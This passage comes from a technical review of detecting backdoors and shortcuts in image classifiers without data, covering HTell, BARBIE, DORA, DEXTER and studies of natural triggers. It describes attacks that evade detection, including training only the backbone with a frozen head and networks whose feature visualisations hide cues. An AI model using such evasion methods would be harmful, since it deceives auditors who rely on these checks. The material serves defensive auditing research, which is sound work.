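Suppose the head is a single layer, so that the logit of class $i$ is $w_i\cdot h+b_i$. A trigger changes the activations from $h$ to $h+\delta$. For the attack to work, the target class $t$ has to beat every other class $j$ by some margin $\Delta$:

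$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot h+(w_t-w_j)\cdot\delta+(b_t-b_j)\ \geq\ \Delta$$

The first term depends on the clean picture, and it is usually negative when $j$ is the picture's true class. The other two terms have to outweigh it. Training can increase them by making $w_t$ longer, turning it towards $\delta$, or raising $b_t$. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which built a detector that reads only the final layer's parameters, found that the change differs between models. In one ResNet18 with a blended trigger, for example, the target's bias rose while its weights stayed ordinary. The HTell paper argues that all these changes enlarge or distort the region of activation space that the head assigns to $t$, so more random points fall inside it.

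The procedure has six steps:

1. Separate the head from the backbone, the part before it that turns a picture into activations.
2. Run 32 pictures of random noise through the backbone and record the range of the activations that reach the head.
3. Choose a distribution for the probes. If the activations are never negative, draw each number uniformly between 0 and 1. If they can have either sign, use a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of at least a third of the largest absolute activation, so that three standard deviations cover the range.
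4. Feed $N$ probes to the head and convert the logits to probabilities, where $p_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ on probe $n$.
5. Summarise each class's response by its mean or its norm:

$$r_i^{\text{mean}}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_{n,i},\qquad r_i^{\text{norm}}=\sqrt{\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_{n,i}^2}$$

6. Flag the model if the largest value exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and report that class as the suspected target.

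The means add up to 1, so a balanced head with ten classes gives each class a mean of 0.1. In one ten-class experiment, the threshold was 0.179. In another experiment with 43 classes, where the balanced value is 0.023, it was 0.081. The norm gives more weight to occasional strong responses. If a class gets a probability of 0.25 on each of four probes, its mean is 0.25 and its norm is 0.5. If it gets 1 on one probe and 0 on the other three, the mean is the same but the norm is 1. The norm is therefore useful when a backdoor makes the head sensitive in only a few directions.

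The distribution used in step 3 has a large effect on detection. With uniform probes, HTell caught 99.1% of backdoored ResNet18 models but only 62.5% of backdoored EfficientNets. With normal probes, it caught 81.3% and 96.8%, respectively. The range of the activations doesn't always indicate which distribution to use. SqueezeNet's activations are never negative, yet HTell uses normal probes for it because its head averages over positions in the picture, which would smooth out the response to uniform probes.

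### Testing HTell on thousands of models

HTell's developers trained more than 6,000 backdoored models and more than 700 clean ones, covering four datasets, 14 architectures and 21 attacks. The main test used 4,850 of the backdoored models and 426 of the clean ones. HTell detected the backdoor and named the right target class in 99.03% of the backdoored models, and it wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. It averaged 12.69 milliseconds per model on a graphics processor.

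The developers also ran other detectors, including MM-BD, on a smaller set of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. MM-BD optimises an input for each class to maximise the gap between that class's logit and the next highest, then looks for a class with an unusually large gap.

| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-TND | 7.3% | 9.1% | 2.5 hours |
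| FreeEagle | 35.0% | 12.5% | 9 minutes |
| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 minutes |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% | 1.7 hours |
| HTell | 99.0% | 1.7% | 12 milliseconds |

BARBIE's results differ sharply from those its own developers published. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, optimise activations for each class, as FreeEagle does, and then mix the activations of two classes. Their relative competition score for classes $b$ and $k$ is the smallest share of $k$'s activations that changes the model's answer from $b$ to $k$:

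$$\mathrm{RCS}_{b\to k}=\min\{\beta : g\big((1-\beta)h_b+\beta h_k\big)\text{ gives class }k\}$$

A target class that dominates the mixture has unusually high scores, but triggers tailored to each picture can produce unusually low ones. BARBIE computes the scores for every pair of classes, along with averages and other statistics, and compares them with the ranges found in known clean models. In tests on triggers that work on every class, Zhang and colleagues caught at least 91% of the backdoored models in every setting, with false positive rates from 0.3% to 3.7%.

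HTell's developers suggest that BARBIE flagged 59% of their clean models because the models had started from different random weights and so varied more. Having too few reference models could also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues set the normal ranges with 60 clean models for each dataset, all with the same architecture. The later test had about 150 clean models for calibration, which is seven or eight for each combination of dataset and architecture if they were spread evenly. On any single measurement, a new clean model has a one in four chance of falling outside the range of seven others, but only about a one in thirty chance with 60. BARBIE widens its ranges to allow for this, though perhaps not enough for so few models.

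HTell also needs reference models, and normally images to train them. Its developers used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the distribution, the statistic and the threshold for each architecture. These choices affect the main result. The false positive rate would have been 5.2% if they had used the mean for every architecture instead of the norm for PreactResNet18. They acknowledge that configuring HTell for a new architecture can be difficult.

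In further tests, HTell caught 87 of 88 models with patch triggers designed to avoid detection and falsely flagged three of 88 clean ones. It caught all 48 models when the attacker poisoned 10% of the training images, and 43 of 48 when the attacker poisoned only 1%.

Some backdoors, such as those that send each class to a different target, don't favour a single class. For these, the developers compare the suspect model's whole list of class responses with the average list from clean models. This version caught 693 of 700 such backdoors and flagged eight of 210 clean models. For attacks that poison images without changing their labels, it caught 86 of 88 and flagged three of 30 clean models. The benchmark has no separate test for triggers that work only on certain source classes, which FreeEagle was designed to find.

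The developers show that clean and backdoored versions of two object detector architectures respond differently to noise, but they report no backdoor detection rates. They note that many object detectors lack a comparable head, so an auditor would have to insert the probes elsewhere.

### Leaving the head unchanged

An attacker who knows about HTell can train a clean model, freeze its head, and then train only the backbone on poisoned images. The head is still that of a clean model, so probing it reveals very little. HTell detected only 10.7% of such models on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on German road signs. The attack lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point, and the trigger worked slightly more often than before.

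The developers then inserted the probes one block earlier, in the last part of the backbone, and caught 92.1% and 89.3%. The attacker could respond by freezing that block too, but freezing may become harder for blocks closer to the input image.

Fu and colleagues tested a similar attack on FreeEagle. They trained the early layers of GoogLeNet to give images with the trigger the same activations as clean images of the target class, and trained the rest on clean images. When the attacker and the auditor both split the network at the 10th layer, FreeEagle caught only 44% of the backdoored models, but the trigger worked only about 5% of the time. When the attacker split it at the 22nd layer and the auditor still inspected from the 10th, FreeEagle caught 87%. Inspecting more of the network made this attack harder, although a better way to train the early layers might keep the trigger effective.

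### Pre-trained models

Many suppliers fine-tune a pre-trained model instead of training a classifier from random weights. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a USENIX Security Symposium paper from the German security research centre CISPA, tested data-free detectors on such models, using a benchmark of more than 30,000 models that covers common attacks. Existing detectors failed on most of the pre-trained models, and the researchers warn that good results elsewhere have created a false sense of security. They improved the detectors, but serious weaknesses remained.

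The researchers then built a detector based on convergence speed, which is how quickly an optimisation settles on a solution. It outperformed the existing detectors. Detectors such as FreeEagle and MM-BD use only the end point of a search. Suppose the searches for two classes both end with a probability of 0.99, but one takes 20 steps and the other 200. The end points would look the same, but the number of steps could reveal that one class is unusually easy to reach. The study still lists unresolved problems, so it remains unclear whether an auditor can rely on data-free detection for these models, even with the new signal.

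Pre-training could interfere with backdoor detection by giving some classes very distinctive features. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) explains that such a class can produce a large detection statistic in a clean model and cause a false alarm. In a backdoored model, the class's statistic can match that of the real target, so the target no longer stands out. The paper proposes suppressing each class's ordinary features during the search. The statistic should then fall for every class except the target, where the trigger still contributes to it. An auditor without images would need another way to estimate those ordinary features.

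Pre-training could also weaken the signal that HTell measures. A backbone trained on a million photographs may already respond strongly to a yellow square. In the inequality above, this would make $\delta$ large before the attacker changes anything, so a small change to the head could be enough to implant the backdoor. Weight analysis can benefit from pre-training, since the auditor can subtract the original model's weights. An auditor probing the new head has no such baseline, because the original model's head was for different classes.

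HTell's main benchmark does not address the CISPA study's criticism, because its developers describe their clean models as trained from scratch. The study's conclusions about existing methods probably don't cover HTell, which appeared only in May 2026. The experiment that comes closest to addressing the criticism used ResNet18 backbones trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, some of which contained a backdoor. The developers trained new heads on these backbones to recognise road signs or house numbers, and HTell caught 119 of 120 backdoored classifiers without flagging any of 60 clean ones. But the backbones had learned from only 50,000 small pictures, and the developers had set the thresholds on other classifiers of the same kind, so an auditor who receives a fine-tuned model with a much larger backbone can't assume the same accuracy.

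### How many alarms would be correct

Even if HTell's published rates hold, most of its alarms could be false. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and a model-sharing platform checks 100,000 models. Of the 100 backdoored models, HTell would flag 99. It would also flag 2.11% of the 99,900 clean ones, or about 2,108. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.9903\times0.001}{0.9903\times0.001+0.0211\times0.999}\approx0.045$$

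or about one in 22. The false positive rate comes from nine false alarms among 426 clean models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%. Between about 2% and 9% of the alarms would then be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. To confirm a rate that low, the developers would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm.

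At the same rates, a pass is more informative than an alarm. Only about one in 100,000 of the models HTell clears would have a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 before the check. This assumes attackers don't adapt. If they all froze the head and HTell caught only 5% of their models, about one in 1,030 cleared models would still have a backdoor, barely fewer than before the check.

The platform could rank the models by their highest response instead of using a threshold. HTell tested this on mixed collections and measured average precision, which is 100% if every backdoored model ranks above every clean one. With ten backdoored models and 100 clean ones on CIFAR-10, average precision was between 91% and 100%, depending on the architecture. If only one model in 1,000 were backdoored, there would be 999 clean models for each backdoored one instead of ten, so the top of the ranking would probably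 contain more false alarms.

HTell would need about 21 minutes to scan all 100,000 models, which leaves time to check the 2,207 alarms with a slower method. FreeEagle takes up to 18 minutes per model, so checking them on one graphics processor could take up to 27 days. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, FreeEagle caught 65% of backdoored models and flagged 4% of clean ones. At those rates, and if its mistakes were independent of HTell's, about 43% of the models flagged by both detectors would be backdoored. At the rates FreeEagle had in the HTell comparison, only about 12% would be. The real share could be even lower, because a class with unusually distinctive features might cause both detectors to flag the same clean model. The platform could instead ask the suppliers of the flagged models for clean images and run trigger inversion.

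## Generating images from the model to find shortcuts

An auditor without any images can generate some from the model and inspect them for the cues it has learned. Probing with noise can point to a suspicious class, and weight analysis can produce a suspicion score, but neither shows what those cues are. Seeing them matters most for shortcuts, because a person has to judge whether a cue belongs to the task.

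### Optimising a picture from noise

Activation maximisation searches for an input that makes one part of a network respond as strongly as possible. The part can be a single neuron inside the network or the logit of a class. If $f_i$ is its activation, the search looks for

$$\tilde x_i=\underset{x\in\Theta}{\arg\max}\ f_i(x)$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of pictures the search may consider. As in DF-TND, the auditor starts from random noise and uses gradients to adjust the picture, typically for several hundred steps. The search needs no data. Researchers call the result a feature visualisation.

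If the search can change every pixel freely, it often produces static that activates the neuron but that people can't interpret. A widely used method reduces this by building the image from waves of different frequencies and randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling it before each step. Shapes and textures still activate the neuron after these random changes, while fine static usually doesn't. Other methods search only among images that a separate image generator can produce.

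If a classifier has learned to recognise cartons by a watermark, the picture that maximises its "carton" logit might contain bits of lettering, which could reveal the shortcut even to an auditor who has no watermarked photographs. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from CLIP, in which one neuron responds to *Star Wars*. The picture generated from the neuron shows this, but the ImageNet photographs that activate it most do not, because ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures.

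A generated picture shows a pattern that is enough to activate the neuron, but not how much the model relies on that pattern in ordinary photographs.

### Comparing neurons by their pictures

One layer can have thousands of neurons, too many for a person to inspect. DORA selects a few worth looking at. It assumes that a neuron that detects something foreign to the task, such as lettering, will respond differently from neurons that detect fur, wheels or leaves. The procedure has five steps:

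1. Generate several pictures for every neuron in the layer, typically five.
2. Feed all the pictures to the network. For each neuron $i$, make a list $r_i$ of how strongly every neuron in the layer responds, on average, to the pictures made for $i$.
3. Compute the distance between each pair of neurons from the angle between their lists:

$$d(i,j)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\cos(r_i,r_j)}{2}}$$

4. Flag the neurons that are much further from their nearest neighbours than those neighbours are from theirs. The usual setting flags about 1% of the layer.
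5. Have a person look at the pictures for the flagged neurons.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the pictures made for each neuron excite it at 10 and the other at 2. The lists are $(10,2)$ and $(2,10)$, and the distance between them is 0.55. If each neuron's pictures excited the other at 8, the distance would be 0.11.

To test the method, Bykov and colleagues trained a network on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then tried to pick out the ten digit outputs from the distances alone. Averaged over five ways of detecting outliers, the AUC was 0.76, or 0.89 with a version of the distance that uses only the responses of the two neurons being compared. This was an easy test because white digits on a black background look nothing like photographs.

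In an ordinary ImageNet ResNet18, DORA flagged a neuron whose generated images resembled Chinese characters. The researchers pasted random characters onto photographs, and the neuron's response separated the altered photographs from the originals with an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer. The model mostly classified the images generated from this neuron and its neighbours as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". SpRAy had found Chinese characters on cartons by clustering heatmaps from a different network, so two very different methods point to the same shortcut.

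Four of the 13 neurons that DORA flagged in MobileNetV2 also produced pictures resembling Chinese characters. In DenseNet121, DORA flagged a neuron that detects Latin letters only after the researchers raised the share of flagged neurons from 1% to 3.5%. When they then fine-tuned all of that network's weights on chest X-rays, the neuron's AUC for detecting letters fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. X-rays often contain letters, so a client could inherit this shortcut from a pre-trained model. But the experiment did not test whether the diagnoses depended on the letters.

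A flagged neuron isn't necessarily a problem. In CLIP, the strongest outlier detected white backgrounds, and the others seemed to detect rare but natural things. The researchers found a cluster of neurons for pornographic images by looking through a map of the layer by hand.

DORA can also miss a cue that many neurons detect, because those neurons no longer stand out. It might similarly miss the water behind waterbirds, since water is common in photographs and a neuron that detects it would probably look ordinary. DORA can flag suspicious neurons without any images, but the researchers needed photographs to confirm that the neurons responded to real lettering.

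### Drawing the pictures with a diffusion model

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search over words instead of pixels. They use Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns a text prompt into a realistic picture, and look for the prompt whose pictures most excite the classifier:

1. Write a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a … with … and …". BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, chooses a word for each blank. An adjustable list of 768 numbers, placed before the sentence, steers its choices.
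2. Have Stable Diffusion draw a picture from the completed sentence.
3. Run the classifier on the picture, and use gradients to adjust the 768 numbers so that the target class becomes more likely. All the models keep their weights.
4. Repeat this for up to 5,000 steps, and collect 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class.
5. Have GPT-4o mini, a language model that accepts images, describe each picture in one sentence. A second copy reads the descriptions and writes a report on what the class seems to depend on and whether it is biased.

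The search minimises

$$L=-\log p_t-\sum_i\log s_i(y_i)$$

where $p_t$ is the classifier's probability for the target class, $y_i$ is the best word found so far for blank $i$, and $s_i(y_i)$ is the probability that BERT gives it. The second term is needed because the classifier's gradient is very weak by the time it reaches the 768 numbers. A word's average result over all its pictures decides whether it becomes $y_i$, so one lucky picture has little effect.

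The search takes about ten minutes per class. On the same hardware, a model with 1,000 classes would take about a week.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts on 30 classes from SalientImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with labels for the features a classifier uses most. The five main features were all spurious in half of the classes and all part of the object in the other half. Stable Diffusion generated 100 images for each prompt, and the table shows the share that the classifier assigned to the intended class.

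| Prompt | Spurious features | Object features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1% | 86.4% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% |
| Captions from DiffExplainer, an earlier diffusion method | 33.2% | 47.7% |
| DEXTER | 63.0% | 87.9% |

When the classifier relied on the object, the class name worked almost as well as DEXTER's prompt. DEXTER's advantage came from the classes with spurious features, where a picture of the object alone often wasn't enough. For "dogsled", for example, none of the five main features included a sled. But the search doesn't always reveal the spurious features. In one run for "patio", a class whose five main features are all spurious, the chosen word went from "head" and "book" through "tree" and "house" to "terrace" and finally "patio", which reveals none of those features.

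DEXTER's results are clearest on Waterbirds. It found the words "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. From these words, an auditor could suspect that the model relies on the background, without seeing any images from the dataset. For blond hair in CelebA, the words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl", two of which point to gender.

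The researchers then used the words to repair the classifiers. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.5% on Waterbirds and 91.3% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for ordinary training. The same kind of retraining with the true group labels reached 89.9% and 90.0%. Only the search for words was data-free, although the paper lists DEXTER as using no data in this comparison. To retrain the classifiers, the researchers matched the words to the training pictures with CLIP, sorted those pictures into groups using the class labels, and trained on the groups.

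### Reports on a biased face classifier

Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER's written reports separately on FairFaces, a collection of face photographs balanced across seven demographic groups. They trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on equal numbers of men and women in both classes, and the other on too many men in the younger class and too many women in the older one. DEXTER's reports were correct for both classes of both models, although the wording for the biased model's younger class was only that it "may exhibit some bias".

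In the user study, 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the reports from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.0. The question told them whether the classifier had a gender bias and asked whether the report identified this correctly. The ratings therefore show that people thought the reports matched the answer they had been given, not that they could have learned it from the reports.

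The same people also compared generated pictures with heatmaps on real photographs from SalientImageNet. They more often found similarities of meaning or context in DEXTER's pictures, and of shape, colour or texture in DiffExplainer's. This comparison tests how well the pictures match the heatmaps, which can themselves be misleading.

As another check, the researchers had the same language model write reports from real training pictures. These reports had an average similarity of 0.90 to DEXTER's, where 1 would mean identical in meaning. But all the reports follow a fixed outline, so they would be fairly similar whatever their findings.

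### Borrowed data

DEXTER is data-free only in the sense that its search needs no images from the task. BERT, CLIP, Stable Diffusion and GPT-4o mini all learned from very large collections of text or images, and DEXTER can find only what these models can express. To appear in a report, a cue has to get through several stages:

- **Words.** Each blank takes one entry that exists in the vocabularies of both BERT and CLIP. The search has to piece together anything else from other words.
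- **Drawing.** Stable Diffusion has to draw the cue in a form the classifier recognises. It can probably draw a ruler, but perhaps not the faint noise that one hospital's scanner leaves in its images.
- **Description.** GPT-4o mini has to mention the cue in a one-sentence caption, and the second copy has to treat it as important.

If a cue fails at any stage, the report doesn't mention it, so an auditor can't tell whether the method missed the cue or the model doesn't use it.

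The outside models can also add biases of their own. Suppose that, for a given prompt, Stable Diffusion draws men in a share $q$ of its pictures. The classifier assigns a share $a_m$ of the pictures of men to the target class, and a share $a_w$ of the pictures of women. Among the pictures that reach the report, the share of men is

$$\frac{q\,a_m}{q\,a_m+(1-q)\,a_w}$$

If Stable Diffusion draws 80% men and the classifier treats both sexes alike, 80% of the accepted pictures show men. The share is also 80% if Stable Diffusion draws equal numbers of men and women but the classifier accepts 80% of the men and 20% of the women. The language model would receive the same mix of pictures in both cases, although only the second classifier is biased. An auditor could tell the two cases apart by also counting the rejected pictures of each sex.

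The FairFaces reports may contain biases of this kind. The report on the younger class of the biased model begins with a preference for light brown and medium brown skin, and near the end mentions only a "slight focus" on men. The researchers had planted a gender bias but no skin-tone bias. The skin tones could reflect the classifier, Stable Diffusion or the captions, since GPT-4o mini was instructed to describe each person's ethnicity. The paper doesn't determine which.

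In one of two tests of outside influence, Carnemolla and colleagues started the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the final prompts worked as well as before. This shows that the search can recover from a bad start, but Stable Diffusion's own biases affect every picture, not just the first.

In the other test, they took the most prominent cue from each SalientImageNet report and added it to a prompt with the class name. On average, the classifier assigned 81.1% of the pictures to the class, up from 64.7% without the cue. The share rose in 20 of the 30 classes, stayed the same in seven and fell in three. For "rifle", adding "individuals in dark clothing" lowered it by 17 points. Most of the reported cues therefore affect the classifier, at least in pictures made by Stable Diffusion. The test can't reveal cues that the reports left out.

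### Comparing normal and altered models

A good visualisation should look different when a model has an unwanted dependence. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested this with 12 normal ResNet-50 models, which differed only in their random starting point, and 24 models with known anomalies. They tried four kinds of heatmap and one method that generates pictures, called Caricatures. A caricature starts from a real image $x$ and searches for a picture $x'$ that excites a chosen layer $\ell$ in the same direction:

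$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\ \langle f_\ell(x'),f_\ell(x)\rangle$$

The researchers made visualisations of 50 ImageNet pictures for every model. Let $z$ be the visualisation from the inspected model and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ the ones from the normal models. The anomaly score is

$$A=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i d(z,z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(z_i,z_j)}$$

where $d$ estimates how different two pictures look to a person. A score near 1 means that the inspected model differs from the normal ones about as much as they differ from one another. A method detects an anomalous model if the model's average score is higher than that of every normal model.

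Ten of the 24 models were trained in unusual ways that changed their behaviour on all pictures, such as with added noise. The other 14 had subtler anomalies. Six had backdoors, and four were trained on pictures with the class number printed in the corner, which is a shortcut. One was trained on pictures with blurred faces, and three were trained without a certain class. The table shows how many each method detected.

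| Method | Unusual training (10) | Backdoor (6) | Printed number (4) | Blurred faces (1) | Missing class (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures detected every backdoored model but only one of the four with the printed number, while integrated gradients did the reverse. An auditor who doesn't know what to expect would have no reason to prefer either method, and using both would still miss the blurred faces and missing classes.

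Denain and Steinhardt also checked whether the anomaly score was higher on pictures where the model misbehaves, such as those with a trigger. For backdoors, the heatmap scores distinguished these pictures well, with AUCs of 0.94 or more. The AUCs for Caricatures ranged from 0.37 to 0.93, depending on the layer and model. For the printed number, most Caricatures results were close to chance.

The researchers designed these tests to be easy, so failures are more informative than successes. The normal models had the same architecture and training data, and half of the backdoored models had learned from data in which 30% to 50% of the images were poisoned.

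The study doesn't cover pictures generated without an input image, such as DORA's. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined those in *Don't trust your eyes*, and built networks whose feature visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks process natural images. A dishonest supplier could use this to hide a cue. They also found that ordinary networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images, so a picture can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the model. They proved that feature visualisation can reliably explain only a very small set of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. The neuron that DORA linked to Chinese characters did respond to characters on real photographs, but an auditor without photographs couldn't have checked this.

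### Recognising a planted trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people can recognise a trigger from generated pictures. They planted 12 backdoors in an ImageNet classifier. Four were triggered by a patch, four by a visual style such as wood grain, and four by an everyday object. For the object triggers, they changed only the labels, for example by relabelling some photographs that already contained a fork as cicadas. The resulting dependence on the object is very similar to a shortcut.

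In the study, 1,000 participants saw either ten pictures from one of nine methods or the pictures from all nine, then chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and participants chose correctly 49% of the time with the best single method. Combining all nine did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. None of the methods revealed the visual styles.

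Images that maximise the target class's logit were among the most helpful when a small pattern-drawing network produced them. Images built from waves, as in DORA, showed no convincing success. Images for neurons inside the audited model helped less than images for the class itself. Several of the better methods needed real photographs, on which they optimised patches, and a pretrained image generator, in addition to the model.

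*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun et al., 2024) reports a follow-up in which one entry beat the 49% record. The teams also tried to identify four secret trigger objects in the same model: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five teams found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon. One of the teams that found all four ranked concepts by name instead of generating images. Both of them compared the suspect model with a clean one, which an auditor may not have.

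One team that found three triggers used a form of activation maximisation. They reported that maximising a class's logit tended to hide the trigger behind the class's natural features. Changing the objective reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Shortcuts usually have a weaker effect than triggers, so they could be even harder to see.

Another team used an approach closer to DEXTER's. The team recovered a trigger with gradients, had CLIP describe it, and used a diffusion model to redraw it more clearly. Its images looked the most realistic of all the entries, but the team mistook the carrot for a basket. A realistic image can therefore show the wrong object, and it is harder to doubt than a blurry one.

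All these tests gave people a large advantage over a real auditor. The pictures came from classes that had a backdoor, and the survey participants also had the right answer among their eight options. An auditor would have to look through up to 1,000 classes without knowing whether any had a problem.

In 2026, Reese and colleagues still described recovered triggers as hard to interpret, and the survey they reported used the same eight-option format. No published study seems to have asked people to find an unknown, accidental shortcut from generated pictures alone. Until one does, an auditor can treat a suspicious picture as a lead to check on real images, but can't clear a model just because its pictures look normal.

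## What a model-only result can establish

Better detectors would reduce many of the errors described so far, but an auditor can't learn everything about a model from its weights. Even an auditor who knew exactly how a skin classifier responds to surgical ink couldn't tell from the model how many false alarms the ink will cause, because that also depends on how often doctors use the ink.

### The same model in two clinics

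Suppose that adding ink turns 40% of benign lesions into new false alarms. Let $a$ be the false positive rate without ink, $s$ the increase when a lesion has ink (here 0.40), and $q$ the share of benign lesions that a clinic inks. The clinic's false positive rate is then

$$(1-q)\,a+q\,(a+s)=a+qs$$

With the same model file, the false-alarm rate rises by $0.30\times0.40$, or 12 percentage points, at a clinic that inks 30% of benign lesions, and by 0.4 points at a clinic that inks 1%. Per 1,000 benign lesions, that is 120 extra false alarms at the first clinic and four at the second. The 40% is an assumption, but it is close to the 38-point increase in the melanoma study.

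The formula assumes that doctors ink lesions at random. If they mostly ink lesions that look suspicious, the classifier might have flagged some of those anyway, and the ink would add fewer false alarms.

A group disparity depends on the same quantities. If the false positive rates without ink are equal, the gap between groups A and B is $q_As_A-q_Bs_B$. Suppose ink raises the false positive rate by 40 points in group A and 10 points in group B. If doctors ink 10% of group A's lesions and 40% of group B's, both groups' overall rates rise by four points and there is no disparity. If doctors ink 30% of the lesions in each group, the gap is nine points. The model's unequal response to ink therefore doesn't show whether error rates will differ between the groups in practice.

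Even $s$ depends on the hospital's mix of lesions as well as the weights. Suppose ink always adds 2 to the melanoma logit. It then changes the answer only for lesions the classifier would otherwise have cleared by less than 2. These might make up 40% of benign lesions at one hospital and 5% at another with more clear-cut moles. An auditor without real images could estimate the logit change by adding ink to generated pictures, but would need real ones to convert it into a share of false alarms.

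Reese and colleagues measured sensitivity as a change in error rate, using labelled satellite images. For pictures of one true class $y$, they compared two values of an attribute $Z$, such as the time of day:

$$P(\text{error}\mid Z=z,\,y)-P(\text{error}\mid Z=z',\,y)$$

The team divided the difference in error rates by its standard error to get a score. For military facilities, the score for pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00, compared with all other times, was −14.3. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, even though the team tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result. But the score's magnitude grows with the number of pictures, so it doesn't show how large the difference was. The score also assumes that the attributes are independent. If most of the pictures from that hour show one region, the region could be the cause instead.

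How often a cue normally appears matters less if somebody can add it deliberately. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that associates soccer fields with schools. Few military bases have a soccer field, so the cue rarely causes errors, but an adversary could build one to disguise a base. An attacker likewise decides when a backdoor's trigger appears, so a high attack success rate is a reason for concern even if no ordinary picture contains the trigger.

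An auditor's questions about a cue therefore need different kinds of evidence:

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Does the cue change the model's output? | The model, and inputs the auditor can make |
| How many errors will it cause? | Images or records from the place of use |
| Will some groups get more of the errors? | How often the cue appears in each group, and its effect there |
| Should the model use the cue? | A definition of the task |
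| Did somebody plant the dependence? | Evidence of how the developer made the model |

A model-only audit can answer the first question, at least for the inputs it tries.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A model that nobody attacked can still have a trigger that looks like an attacker's work, such as a patch that pushes nearly every picture into one class. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for such triggers in 56 normally trained, published models, most of them image classifiers. They used 20 known attacks as a guide to what the triggers might look like. Every model had at least one natural trigger, for a total of 315. Existing detectors, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

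A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet classifier assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to the same class. A planted trigger in another ImageNet model covered 4.6% of the picture. An auditor who compared only the two patches might well mistake the smaller one for the planted trigger.

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability by four conditions: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger makes it give the wrong class, the same trigger works on most inputs, and a person would still recognise the picture. The definition doesn't depend on who created the trigger or why. They attribute natural triggers mainly to the make-up of the training data.

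The TrojAI evaluators trained the models themselves, so they knew which ones were clean. Reese and colleagues report that across 12 rounds, some of them on text models, 126 of 1,730 clean models (7%) were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams, using each team's best detector. The share ranged from 1% to 14% per round.

The evaluators then compared these models' training settings with those of random sets of clean models. In one round, the wrongly flagged models had generally received stronger adversarial training, which uses slightly altered inputs to make a model harder to fool. In another, half of them came from a single dataset out of 11. Many models with the same settings caused no false alarms, and the evaluators did not establish that the flagged ones contained natural triggers.

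A second experiment looked for such triggers directly, using the models from the September 2022 road-sign round:

1. Take a clean or backdoored model and choose a source class at random.
2. Optimise a patch that makes the model misclassify signs of that class, preferably always as the same other class. Place it on the pictures in a way that closely matches how the evaluators generated the training data.
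3. Repeat this from five random starting points, for three patch sizes, with the patch on the sign or in the background.
4. Compare the attack success rates of clean and backdoored models.

Large background patches worked on nearly every model, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign. Small background patches typically worked less than 20% of the time. Small patches on the sign worked somewhat better. These covered 5% to 15% of the sign, as the planted triggers did. Small patches of random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always had success rates below 10%, so the optimised pattern mattered.

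Clean and backdoored models gave similar results overall, but some small patches worked especially well on backdoored models. The evaluators examined the ones with success rates above 80%. Where the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches made the model classify signs as the attacker's target class, so the evaluators had effectively rediscovered the backdoor. Without the patches related to planted triggers, success rates for clean and backdoored models were similar.

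The evaluators concluded that natural triggers were weaker than planted ones, which worked almost every time. They also concluded that natural triggers did not appear to distort the programme's results, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. Only one of the 108 clean test models in that round had been misclassified as backdoored by half of the teams, so there were few false alarms that natural triggers could explain.

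The difference in strength may not hold for other models either, because the road-sign models had some adversarial training and the evaluators ran only a few searches per model. Tao and colleagues found a small natural patch that worked almost as reliably as a planted trigger, so an auditor can't use a high success rate as proof of an attack.

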